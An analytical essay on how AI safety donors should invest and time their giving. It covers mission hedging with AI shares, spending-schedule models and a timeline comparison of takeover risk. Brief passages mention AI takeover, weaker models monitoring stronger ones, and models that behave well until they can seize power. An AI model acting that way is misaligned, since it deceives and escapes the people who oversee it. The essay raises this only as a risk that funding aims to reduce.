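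The two functions give different results because faster progress directly makes a dollar do more good in the first, while in the second it matters only through how long the donor's investments have to grow. If AGI comes early, the donor will be poorer and each dollar will be worth more, which is a reason to hedge. But the hedge has a lower annual return, so a hedger gives up the most if progress is slow and the difference has many years to compound. If progress is fast, the hedger has little time to profit. At the returns in the first table, a donor in the global market portfolio would be 20% richer than a hedger after five years and 2.2 times as rich after 22 years, the median timeline in the forecasts Dickens used.

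This result applies only to the next dollar. A donor who could rearrange the whole portfolio at once would still want some of the hedge. In the compound-until-AGI version, the hedge made up 4% to 16% of the best portfolio's holdings. With the first function, it was 5% to 24% of the donor's wealth, but that portfolio also involved more borrowing than all but a few charities would consider. When Dickens limited total holdings to twice the donor's wealth, the hedge's share fell to zero.

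Dickens thought the second function might be more accurate. Neither function includes the usable share, so money that arrives just before AGI counts as much as money that arrives years earlier. Including it would usually make hedging look even worse.

### Ten times or a hundred times

Before building this model, Dickens had tested a simpler one in the comments on Hillebrandt's essay. Vollmer's calculation there made an AI portfolio worth an extra 2% a year if money was ten times as useful in a short-timeline world. Dickens replied that Vollmer had assumed too high a return, because a concentrated portfolio loses more to volatility. An investor who loses 50% and then gains 50% has an average return of zero but ends up with only 75% of the original money. As an approximation,

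compound return = average return − volatility² / 2

If the market has a compound return of 5% and a volatility of 15%, and AI shares have the same average return but a volatility of 30%, the compound return of AI shares is only 1.6%. Dickens kept Vollmer's assumption that AI shares return 20% a year in the short-timeline world, so their return in the long-timeline world had to be 1.3%. Under these assumptions, hedging cost the donor 1.1% a year instead of gaining them 2%. But Dickens added that money might plausibly be 100 times as valuable with short timelines, in which case hedging was equivalent to a 24% higher return.

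The 24% is hard to take literally. If the market returns 5% in both worlds, AI shares beat it by only 15 percentage points even in the short-timeline world, so no weighted average of the two worlds can give a 24-point advantage. Reworking the example with weights that add up to one gives about 8 points, which is still a very large gain, and the sign still changes. With these inputs, hedging breaks even when money is roughly 14 times as useful in the short-timeline world, and nobody in the exchange had evidence for a ratio of 10, 14 or 100.

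The example also implies that short timelines are very unlikely. Returns of 20% and 1.3% average 1.6% only if the short-timeline world has a probability of about 2%. If that probability were 20%, with the same short-timeline return and overall average, the portfolio would lose about 3% a year in the long-timeline world, and the break-even ratio would fall to about 2.1.

Vollmer answered that a hedger could limit the extra risk by owning fewer shares overall, and that the best portfolio should contain at least a little extra AI stock. Dickens wrote a program to find the best split. It put 8.2% in the AI portfolio and the rest in the global market, but he warned that the inputs were fairly arbitrary. Another commenter thought a return of 20% a year was far too low for companies that had just built transformative AI. Over ten years, that return would multiply the donor's money by only about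 six.

The main 2022 model implies a modest ratio, although it has no fixed one like Vollmer's. If AI progress has a volatility of 15% a year and each year's surprise is independent, AI is about 2.6 times as advanced after a fairly fast decade (one standard deviation above average) as after a fairly slow one (one below). A dollar is then also about 2.6 times as valuable in the fast case, for a donor with the same wealth in both. The model understates the value of hedging if the true ratio is 10 or 100, and overstates it if money does more good when progress is slow.

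### Donors who can't borrow

The case against hedging depends heavily on donors being able to borrow to invest. Dickens found that most philanthropic investors borrow too little, so adding a diversified portfolio bought with borrowed money helps them a great deal. Dickens concludes that donors who can't borrow at all should probably put their next dollar into the hedge instead. The diversified portfolio is still safer than the hedge, but without borrowing, its return is no longer much higher, and donors trying to do the most good care less about safety than people saving for retirement.

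Many small donors are in this position, or would be unwilling to borrow enough. Dickens estimates that a well-diversified portfolio at 30% volatility would have lost about 70% of its value in the 2008 recession and about 85% in the Great Depression. A charity relying on that portfolio for salaries would have had serious trouble paying them.

The model also ignores any help that buying AI shares gives to AI companies. In that respect, it is too kind to the hedge.

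### How sure Dickens was

Dickens estimated a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not hedge on the margin, and a 60% chance that they should not hold extra AI shares for any reason. The second number is lower because AI shares might beat the market. To do better than the global market portfolio, the hedge needed to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year, even with unfavourable inputs, but to do better than the factor portfolio it needed to beat the stock market by ten.

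Most of the uncertainty was about the model itself. Dickens saw a 20% chance of having missed a critically important consideration, and a 10% chance of having missed one that would make hedging look better. Dickens also thought it 75% likely that the first function overstated the value of hedging, and 90% likely that the less important inputs, taken together, also favoured hedging. A bigger worry, which Dickens credits to the writer Gwern, is that benchmark scores may be almost useless for judging how close AGI is. The volatility estimates would then be meaningless, though AI shares could still follow the kind of progress that matters. Extreme surprises may also be more common than the model's probability distribution allows.

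In the comments, one reader asked why the model borrowed to buy the diversified portfolio but not the AI basket, and Dickens replied that it borrowed to buy both. Dickens also posted unfinished notes on a rougher approach, estimating a 70% chance of a slow takeoff and a 50% chance that a slow takeoff would leave enough time to spend most of the money. Together, these gave a 35% chance that AI shares would pay off in time, enough to justify holding about one percentage point more in the largest technology companies than the market does. Another commenter thought the 50% was high, but added that the market might recognise AI's importance long before AI visibly sped up the economy.

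### What has changed since 2022

Dickens assumed that borrowing would cost 2% a year, slightly more than brokers charged wealthy clients in May 2022. American interest rates rose far above 2% within about a year. For a donor who reaches 30% volatility by borrowing alone, each extra percentage point of borrowing cost lowers the global market portfolio's return by 2.3 points but the hedge's by only 0.2. If expected returns on shares and bonds stayed the same, a rise of about 0.6 points in borrowing costs would erase the 1.3 points that the hedge had to make up. The true effect is smaller because bond returns tend to rise with interest rates, but the 2022 thresholds are no longer reliable.

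The hedge may also work better now. In 2022, AI was a small part of Google's business and few listed companies focused on it, whereas today a donor can buy shares in Anthropic. AI progress may also have become more volatile, given how much METR's doubling time has shortened.

The donor's starting portfolio, by contrast, may now weaken the case for the hedge. Dickens assumed that almost nobody was hedging AI, but Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that large funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are now heavily exposed to it. If the legacy half of the portfolio is already the AI basket, buying more of it does not spread the donor's risk, so the mission-correlated return has to cover the whole four-point gap. At a volatility of 20%, this would require a correlation of about 0.67, which is more than Dickens thought achievable. A donor would need a lower correlation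 if their own wealth and their fellow donors' wealth were invested in something else.

A commenter on Chen's questions doubted the model's main assumption. The commenter suggested that if AI companies crashed, safety funding would lose a lot of money, but that this might be fine "because funding is worth much less in that world". This is the hedger's view in reverse, and the commenter gave no figure for how much less funding would be worth.

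People disagree more about expected returns now than they did in 2022. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money, and that the market doesn't seem to have priced this in. If they are right, the 7% annual return assumed for the hedge is far too low, and AI shares are attractive for profit alone.

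Dickens is still sceptical of forecasts like these. In the comments on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026), a reader suggested expecting returns of 50% to 100% a year from specialist AI funds, based on their record. Dickens replied that a few excellent years are, if anything, weak evidence of lower future returns, because other investors can see the same record. Dickens generally assumes a return of about 5% a year after inflation, but accepts that AI shares may turn out to be a good investment.

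That post uses a median timeline of seven years, much shorter than the 22 in the 2022 forecasts. Over seven years, the four-point gap in annual returns would leave an investor in the global market portfolio about 29% richer than a hedger, compared with 2.2 times as rich over 22 years. The shorter timeline therefore weakens the compound-until-AGI argument against hedging, although it also gives the hedger less time to spend any profits. Dickens's recent work on donors' money has been more about when to give it than what to hold until then. In October 2026, Dickens published an essay on giving now or later for AI safety in the newsletter Philosophical Multicore.

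## Spending models: how short timelines change when to give

A donor choosing between AI shares and an index fund can also give the money away now. Research paid for today is useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, so the donor doesn't need to guess which it will be, and none of the money arrives too late. But the donor gives up the investment return the money would have earned.

The earlier worked example can also include giving now. With the easier problem, an extra unit of research is worth 0.118 in the fast world and 0.035 in the slow one. If a dollar buys as much research now as it will later, a dollar given now is worth about 0.076 on average. A dollar in AI shares is worth 0.156, about twice as much, if the donor can use all the money in both worlds. If the donor can use only a quarter of it in the fast world, a dollar in AI shares is worth 0.046 and a dollar in the index fund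 0.048, so giving now is better than either. AI shares beat giving now only if the donor can use more than about 46% of the money in the fast world.

A whole field can't decide this way, because spending ten years' money in one year would waste much of it. It needs a spending schedule, and Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model to find the best one.

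### Money, research and influence

The model has a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year, the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, which can come from personal connections or from legislation. The rest earns a return. With Cook's estimates filled in, the three stocks change each year as follows:

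change in money M = r × M − research spending − influence spending

change in research R = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in influence I = c × (influence spending)^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The return r starts at 20%, about the yearly growth rate of the effective altruism community's money since 2015, and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 create diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research spending produces 23% more research. Old research loses 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half its value in under three years. The factor c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook put it at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to eventually fall to 0.02 as more groups compete to influence more AI developers.

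Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, S, and can partly substitute for each other. If AGI arrives in year t, the chance of success, Q, depends on S through the same S-shaped curve as in the earlier threshold example. Since the funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, the quantity to maximise is

U = sum over years of (probability that AGI arrives in year t) × Q × exp(−0.02 × t)

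The last factor discounts later successes by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might come first.

The model can also include a "fire alarm", an event after which the funder knows exactly how long remains until AGI. The funder then spends a set fraction of the remaining money before AGI arrives. The main results do not include the alarm.

### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer estimated that AI safety funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, and concluded that funders should spend at least 5% and in some cases up to 35%. The model starts with $4 billion, so funders would spend between $200 million and $1.4 billion in the first year.

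The table gives the approximate average spending rate for 2022 to 2030 under the best schedule found, followed by how much that schedule raises U compared with spending 4% a year forever. An easy problem is one with a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The chance is 10% for a medium problem and 4% for a hard one.

| | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
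| Easy | 25% a year; gain 37.6% | 18% a year; gain 18.4% | 15% a year; gain 11.8% |
| Medium | 30% a year; gain 39.3% | 12% a year; gain 14.9% | 10% a year; gain 12.0% |
| Hard | 35% a year; gain 12.3% | 8% a year; gain 5.85% | 5% a year; gain 1.55% |

The funder spends faster when timelines are shorter, at every level of difficulty, but the effect is strongest when the problem is hard. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the field starts on the flat part of the curve, where extra preparedness changes little, so the funder lets the money grow first. If AGI is likely by 2030, there is no time to let it grow. If the problem is easy, the steep part of the curve is already within reach, so the funder spends quickly whatever the timeline.

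The gains are percentages of U, so a large percentage gain can mean a small change in the chance of success. The summary gives the gain over the community's projected spending as 15% to 50%, but only three of the nine entries exceed 15% and none reaches 40%. The best schedule is usually 5% to 15% better than spending exactly the investment return each year.

A median of 2030 was about eight years away when the model came out. Dickens's recent work uses a median of seven years, so the first column most closely matches a donor who shares that view today.

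In a few cases, the best schedule involves saving money even though AGI will probably arrive soon. Cook and Corlouer call this a wager on long timelines. It resembles mission leveraging, since the funder gives up on success if AGI arrives soon to have more money if it arrives later. Their example assumes a median AGI date of 2030, only a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrives immediately, a low discount rate, and research that can largely replace influence. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 may make the opposite wager and spend heavily now if influence is essential and will soon become expensive.

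The rates fall when the model allows for uncertainty about its inputs. In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples, but its results are much closer to the rates at which funders were already spending than the 12% in the middle of the table.

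The estimate of starting capital was outdated within three weeks of publication. Cook had counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX then collapsed. If the starting capital is a tenth of what Cook assumed, the best schedule is to save more at first in order to reach the steep part of the curve later.

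### What it is worth to know the timeline

A schedule based on the wrong timeline wastes money. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much by comparing two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who goes from being almost certain of the later date to being almost certain of the earlier one, and changes the schedule to match, raises U by 40%. The opposite correction raises it by 20%.

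For a hard problem, the largest gains come from correcting funders who are wrongly confident in short timelines, because they would otherwise spend money that could have grown. Cook also describes this as the general pattern, but that description is inconsistent with the headline figures of 40% and 20%.

Adjusting the spending schedule after moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timeline brings very little gain, because the best schedules at those two levels are similar. Someone who already takes both possibilities seriously therefore has little to gain from studying forecasts for another few months, at least for deciding how fast to spend. Cook adds that when actual spending is far below the best rate even for medium timelines, it makes sense to push for more spending whichever forecast is right.

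### Why Dickens found a slower rate

An earlier, simpler model by Dickens of whether to give now or later also led to faster spending when timelines were short, but at much lower rates. With a median AGI date around 2050, spending peaked at about 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, donors spent 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI had not arrived. With a median a century away, they spent nothing for 50 years.

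In that model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. If the total reaches an unknown threshold before AGI arrives, humanity survives and the donors receive a benefit equal to the logarithm of the money they have left. Otherwise, everyone dies and the money is worthless.

Most of the gap comes from how the models value leftover money. Cook and Corlouer give it no value, so their funder has no reason to save money except to spend it on safety later. An earlier draft of Dickens's model made the same assumption, and its best schedules spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. Dickens changed the assumption because he worried that the conclusion was trivial if donors had nothing else to buy.

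A reader objected that an altruist should care about little except survival, since the amount of money donors have left would make hardly any difference to the value of a surviving civilisation. Dickens agreed that the logarithm was not obviously the better choice. Those who share MacAskill's view that money can improve the future after the transition have more reason to value what is left, but a logarithm is still an arbitrary way to do it because the result depends on the unit used to count the money. Suppose donors could finish with either $1 billion or $2 billion. If the money is counted in dollars, the logarithm of the larger sum is 3.3% higher, so spending the second billion is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than 3.3% of its current value. If the same money is counted in millions of dollars, the threshold is 10%.

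Despite the low rates, Dickens thought there was a more than 50% chance that the best rate was higher than the rate at which the longtermist community was then spending.

### Money after the fire alarm

The fire alarm is the part of the 2022 model closest to the hedger's problem, because AI shares may well peak around the time the alarm sounds. An alarm that lets the funder spend 10% of the remaining money over six months raises U by 36%, and one that lets the funder spend 20% over a year raises it by 56%.

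These figures measure the benefit of having an alarm at all, but an extra dollar spent after the alarm adds very little. Cook and Corlouer expected panic, poor coordination and tight security at AI companies to make outside money less useful, so they set the exponent for research at 0.05 after the alarm, compared with 0.3 before it. Their calculations measure spending in millions of dollars, so $400 million a year buys only 35% more research than $1 million a year. The exponent for influence, 0.1, is nearly as low. They also listed reasons why returns might improve, such as a clearer picture of what AGI looks like and a public more willing to listen, but judged these weaker.

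In a comment, the economist Philip Trammell, who also models when philanthropists should spend, pointed out a mistake here. The value of spending after the alarm, compared with before it, depends on the units used for money. The table below shows the size of the error for research spending of $400 million a year, leaving out the effect of earlier research.

| Unit of money | Research bought after the alarm, compared with before | Research bought by the next dollar, compared with before |
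|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Millions of dollars | 22% | 4% |
| Billions of dollars | 126% | 21% |

Changing the units of spending multiplies the results before and after the alarm by different amounts, because the exponents differ. When spending is measured in billions, the lower exponent makes total spending more productive after the alarm, the opposite of what Cook and Corlouer intended.

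Trammell thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable, though he thought the general approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole budget. Cook replied that this error does not affect the main results, because they assume no spending after the alarm, and that measuring in millions at least makes the lower exponent work in the intended direction. In a future version, he planned to use the same exponent before and after the alarm and add a separate multiplier for how productive spending is. That would solve the problem, though someone would still have to choose the multiplier.

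This objection therefore makes the 36% and 56% gains doubtful, but not the rates of 5% to 35%. Cook also accepted that the main rates are probably too high if there will be many good ways to spend money after an alarm.

### One funder or many

Trammell's other objection is that a donor who controls only part of the money can't look for the best schedule directly, as a funder who controls all of it can. The donor has to consider what other funders will do, including how they will respond to the donor's own choices. This makes the problem a game, which quickly becomes too hard to solve as the model gets more realistic. Trammell's own work treats it as a simple game, which he gave as part of the reason his conclusions differ.

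Cook answered that the project began with funding for work on a narrower risk, that AI causes suffering on a vast scale, which had essentially one large funder. Work on existential risk from AI has more funders, but Cook thought the simplification still worked well enough because those funders share a goal and their grants probably have little effect on how AI companies behave.

The percentages in the table are spending rates for the whole field, not the share of their own money that a small donor should give each year. Suppose the best rate for the field is 12% and the field spends 3%. With an exponent of 0.3, the next dollar of research spending buys about 2.6 times as much as it would if the field were spending at the best rate. A donor with $1 million should then give all of it now, rather than give 12% and invest the rest, because $1 million barely reduces a shortfall of several hundred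 million. If the field were spending too fast, the same donor should save everything.

One reader of the 2022 model doubted that there was a shortfall. The model assumes an endless supply of projects whose quality declines gradually, but funders may already support everything they think does more good than harm. Spending much more could also give the field a reputation for waste. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that funders lacked large, high-return projects and people to vet them, and thought that grants might create more capacity over time. Their equations keep diminishing returns constant, so the model leaves out both the current shortage and any growth in capacity.

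### If everyone's money grows at once

The return on money in these models does not depend on AI progress. It can fall over time in the 2022 version and vary at random in the later simulation, but money never grows faster because AGI is closer. The models therefore leave out the reason for hedging. Their return curves can still help show what happens to a hedger if AI shares boom.

Suppose a small donor's AI shares rise tenfold, and the field's annual research spending also rises tenfold because other donors own similar shares. With an exponent of 0.3, each dollar then buys about a fifth as much research as it does now. The donor has ten times as many dollars, so the money buys about twice as much research as it would have at the start. Waiting is therefore better than giving at the start only if at least half of the money can be used in time.

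Cook's 90% range for the research exponent runs from 0.1 to 0.6, which changes the answer a great deal.

| Exponent | Research bought by $10 after the boom, compared with $1 now | Usable share needed to match giving now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 79% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 50% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 25% |

These figures apply only if the boom happens. The donor also has to account for the possibility that AI shares fall. Chen asked people who know the field how likely frontier AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent cited an AI estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

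The model's test of different starting budgets shows the same crowding. With a budget of $4 billion, an extra $400 million raises U by 1.5 percentage points. Between $6 billion and $40 billion, each extra $400 million raises U by about a third of a percentage point on average.

The exponents in the table are personal guesses by Cook, who reported spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Cook suggested that researchers could instead estimate them from citations or from readers' votes on an alignment forum. There are around 40 guessed inputs like these. The models show which spending schedule follows from a given return curve, but they provide no evidence about the curve's shape or whether it differs when AI progress is fast.

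Today's arguments about saving mostly concern how that curve will change. In Forethought's podcast, MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors should not treat AGI as a deadline. By then, AI workers could do the jobs that organisations struggle to fill, so projects could grow much faster. In the 2022 model's terms, they expect the exponent to rise near the end, whereas Cook and Corlouer expected it to collapse. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

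*Contra MacAskill on saving money* argues that late money will be hard to use. Manifund, the charitable funding platform that published it, points out that new organisations need time to work out what to do and earn trust, and that donors learn from the results of earlier grants. Waiting to give leaves less time for both. The 2026 essay *we need unhobbled donors* adds that the coming wave of money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and argues that individual donors should fund neglected projects before then. Its author, who works on AI safety policy and communications, is confident that donors should give sooner but less sure about the amounts.

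Giving early and saving for later can overlap. Cook and Corlouer built a second model in which the field invests in its own capacity, including skills, people and trust, and draws on that capacity to do direct work that soon loses its value. With a median timeline of 2030, the field should use 5% to 10% of its capacity on direct work each year, and with later medians no more than about 3%. Building capacity counts as saving in this model, even though donors must give money away to fund it. Similarly, Manifund quotes MacAskill as saying that the best grants now will often be those that help donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time.

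MacAskill's main worry about waiting is that philanthropy may grow only through a series of real-world lessons, each depending on the last, that no amount of AI labour could speed up.

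## Structured estimates: is a slower world easier to help?

If philanthropy can grow only by learning one lesson after another, a dollar should do more good in a slow-progress world, because there is more time to learn. But governments, companies and other donors would also have more time to take up the same problems. Most attempts to weigh these effects list reasons on each side, but one from Forethought quantifies part of the comparison.

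### The case for the fast world

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early. Nobody knows when a danger will arrive, and more people will probably work on it later. If it comes early, fewer people will have worked on it by then, so an extra piece of work makes a bigger difference because work has diminishing returns.

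The effect could be large. Suppose the field has done 5 units of safety work so far, will do 1 unit in the coming year, and increases its annual output by 20% a year after that. The total will be 7.2 units after two years and 31 after ten. If every doubling of the total is equally valuable, an extra unit is worth about 4.3 times as much when transformative AI is two years away as when it is ten years away.

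This result depends mostly on the assumption about doublings, which means that returns diminish from the start. In the threshold model with the harder problem, extra research was worth more once researchers had already done a lot, so neglect in the fast world did not make extra research there more valuable.

The fast world is probably also more dangerous. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, focuses on AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The most practical defences use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones and help train them, and they work less well if capabilities rise quickly. However, today's models learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align, and a system built by 2027 would probably be trained the same way. MacAskill and Taylor still think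 takeover risk is higher with short timelines. That means there is more risk to reduce, but not necessarily that each dollar reduces it by more.

### The case for the slow world

Some projects produce results only after many years. The note's examples include reaching out to students, who need time to build careers, and supporting junior politicians, who may later reach powerful offices. Building an AI safety field in China would also take a long time, and it would matter most if China had caught up by then.

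Longer timelines probably also mean a slower takeoff. If each improvement in AI is harder to achieve, progress takes longer both before and after the automation of research. Donors might then have an extended period in which they could hire AI researchers about as capable as humans and keep them under control. Once an AI system can do a job, a donor can pay for as many copies as they can afford. (How much useful safety research this buys is a matter for experiments.)

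The extra time could also make the donor's money less useful, because governments and other philanthropists would have years to notice the danger and might deal with much of it themselves.

### Three dates for automated research

The note compares the impact of the same kinds of work in three scenarios, in which AI companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is.

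In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely reaches advanced AI first, better software drives a rapid takeoff, and governments have done little to prepare. Safety donors are fairly rich from their AI investments but probably can't spend most of the money well in time. In the 2035 scenario, AI has had nearly a decade to spread through the economy. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken the current leaders, and there is a substantial chance that China is ahead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower still, which would help donors use AI labour, but the safety field may be crowded, or the important decisions may be made in China.

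MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways to help, using

expected value of the future = P × K

P is the probability of avoiding an AI takeover. K is how good the future will be if there is no takeover, on a scale where 0 is a future after takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Work to prevent takeover raises P, and each percentage point is worth more if K is high. Work on other problems, such as coups carried out with AI, raises K and is worth more if P is high.

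For work that raises K, the note tentatively favours 2045. Its authors expect P to be higher with longer timelines, but can't tell whether K is easier to raise early or late. People would understand the problems better by 2045, but today's safety researchers have close ties to the leading AI companies, and a Chinese or government-run project would probably be harder to influence. If P were 60% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2045 one (invented figures), the same increase in K would be worth a third more in 2045.

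For work against takeover, the comparison also depends on the size of K at each date. The two authors estimated this separately.

### The calculation

They treat K as the chance of reaching a future close to the best possible one, and assume this requires avoiding four kinds of failure. Each probability in the table is conditional on no takeover and on success in the rows above. The last row is the product of the four factors.

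| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
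| K | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are "good enough" if careful reflection on them would lead to the right values. The last failure happens when people fix their values too early, or when groups with different values don't reach deals that would benefit them all.

Taylor's 76% shows how one of these inputs came about. If automation comes by 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country, and a 50% chance that this would end in extreme concentration. The American figures are 85% and 22%. Together they give

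0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.237

which leaves a chance of about 76% that power stays more widely spread. The same sum gives 80% for 2035, matching the table, but about 73% for 2045, where Taylor put 75%.

The published result for 2045 contains a larger error. The note gives Taylor's K as 0.14, but the four factors multiply to 0.157. Taylor's 2035 figure is therefore 75% higher than the 2045 one, not 93% as stated. With the same unrounded arithmetic, MacAskill's 2035 figure is 62% higher, not 58%. Neither correction changes the order of the three dates.

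The comparison between 2027 and 2035 barely changes without rounding. In the note, K is 29% higher in 2035 by Taylor's estimates and 54% higher by MacAskill's, and the unrounded figures are 31% and 56%. If a donation would lower the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, it would need to lower it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good by Taylor's estimates, or about 1.6 by MacAskill's.

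### What the gap rests on

Almost all of the difference comes from the third and fourth rows. If these had the same values in 2027 as in 2035, K would be only 4% higher in 2035 for Taylor and 6% higher for MacAskill. But these rows also have the least support. Taylor describes the numbers in both as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the fourth.

The note names extreme concentration of power as the main reason short timelines lower the value of the future, but that row of the table accounts for a difference of only 5% to 8%. The claim could still be true indirectly, because both authors think a less extreme concentration, with perhaps 100 people holding power, would make it less likely that those in power have good values.

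The two authors' similar rankings of the dates are only weak evidence, because they used the same four factors and shared arguments, and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the considerations in the fourth row. They had expected the longest timelines to have the best futures, but changed their minds after thinking about how much influence China might have by then. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily lead them to rank 2027 first. The conclusion they want readers to draw is that the comparison should include K.

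Some donors may not accept even that, because they mainly want people to survive and care much less about whether the surviving civilisation is close to the best possible one. For them, K is about the same at every date, and the 2035 scenario loses its advantage of 31% to 56%.

The size of K also affects whether raising K or raising P looks better. If P is 60%, raising K by one point adds 0.006 to the value of the future. Raising P by one point adds 0.0027 with Taylor's K for 2035, but only 0.0007 with MacAskill's. With MacAskill's numbers, a point of K adds nearly nine times as much value as a point of P, which helps explain why he is willing to hold money until survival is secure.

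### Workers and funders

According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work against takeover at once could plausibly reduce risk by enough in the 2027 scenario to make up for the lower K. Dates closer to 2035 look better for funders, because in a short timeline the field would probably be short of people more than money, and tens of billions of dollars would be difficult to spend well without time to train researchers and start projects.

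Part of this argument needs adjusting before a donor can use it to choose investments. The note favours later dates partly because the community's resources will have grown by 10% to 25% a year, as they have in the past. But the earlier formula already counts growth in the donor's own money in its payoff term, so that growth should not count again in the value of each dollar. Growth in everyone else's money makes the donor's dollar worth less.

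Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 gives a rough idea of the effect. If spending grew 10% a year from 2027 to 2035, it would reach 2.1 times its starting level, and an extra dollar would buy 1.7 times as much research in 2027 as in 2035. If it grew 25% a year, it would reach 6 times its starting level, and an extra dollar would buy 3.5 times as much research in 2027. If the same research removes the same amount of takeover risk at both dates, and all the 2035 money is usable, a 2027 dollar does as much good as a 2035 dollar when its usable share reaches the level below.

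| | Field grows 10% a year | Field grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Using Taylor's K | 77% | 37% |
| Using MacAskill's K | 92% | 45% |

So crowding could outweigh the better future in 2035, but only if a good part of the money is usable in 2027. The calculation also assumes that the field doesn't get better at using money as it grows. If the supply of trained people and good organisations grows as fast as the money, the crowding disappears and a 2035 dollar does more good than a 2027 dollar, even when all the 2027 money is usable.

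The usable share in the table refers to an extra dollar, and it could be much lower than the average for the field. If safety funders already hold more than they can spend before research is automated, another dollar may add nothing. A small donor could avoid this problem by finding projects that large funders have overlooked, since the problem the note describes concerns tens of billions of dollars, not a well-chosen $100,000. Finding such projects takes knowledge of the field, which makes the donor's position more like that of the experienced people for whom the note favours 2027.

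According to the January note, there would be little time to use controlled human-level AI labour in the 2027 scenario. On Forethought's podcast in July, MacAskill and Davidson were more hopeful about spending during an intelligence explosion. They discussed a window of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for those who adapt faster than large institutions, as cheap thinking changes the relative prices of other things. They also thought donors could direct AI researchers towards neglected subjects like defences against engineered diseases. If that window exists and lasts long enough, the usable share in a fast world could be far higher than the note suggests.

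### Who else will do the work

How neglected safety work is may depend more on takeoff speed than on when advanced AI arrives. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued this in a 2022 essay, *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk*. If takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worry about catastrophe will do most of the relevant research. If takeoff is slow, AI will be a big part of the economy before it is dangerous, and many of the same faults will show up in weaker systems first. Companies will then work on those faults for ordinary business reasons, so Shlegeris argues that people worried about catastrophe should try to predict what companies will leave undone and work on that.

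A mission hedger needs a slow takeoff to have time to spend the profits, but that is also when other people do the most safety work. An extra dollar might do the most good in a world with a long timeline and a sudden takeoff, because donors would have years to prepare and few others would see the need. AI shares would do little for a donor in that world, because most of their rise would come at the very end.

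A hedger can avoid this problem by funding work that companies leave undone. AI developers have good commercial reasons to fix a model that invents facts or deletes a customer's files. They have less commercial reason to look for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power, because no customer would notice the fault beforehand. If an AI boom attracts a lot of money to the first kind of work and little to the second, funding for the second could still be scarce in a slow takeoff.

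The short timeline now unfolding has some features of Shlegeris's slow takeoff. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", so AI became commercially important before it could replace AI researchers. Safety work in a fast-progress world may therefore be less neglected than we would expect if short timelines came with a sudden takeoff.

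### Recent arguments for acting on short timelines

Oscar Delaney, who commented on a draft of the Forethought note, leans against its advice to funders. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists reasons on both sides and finds those for short timelines a bit stronger. Delaney suggests that the safety community should perhaps focus on 30th-percentile timelines, meaning the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving.

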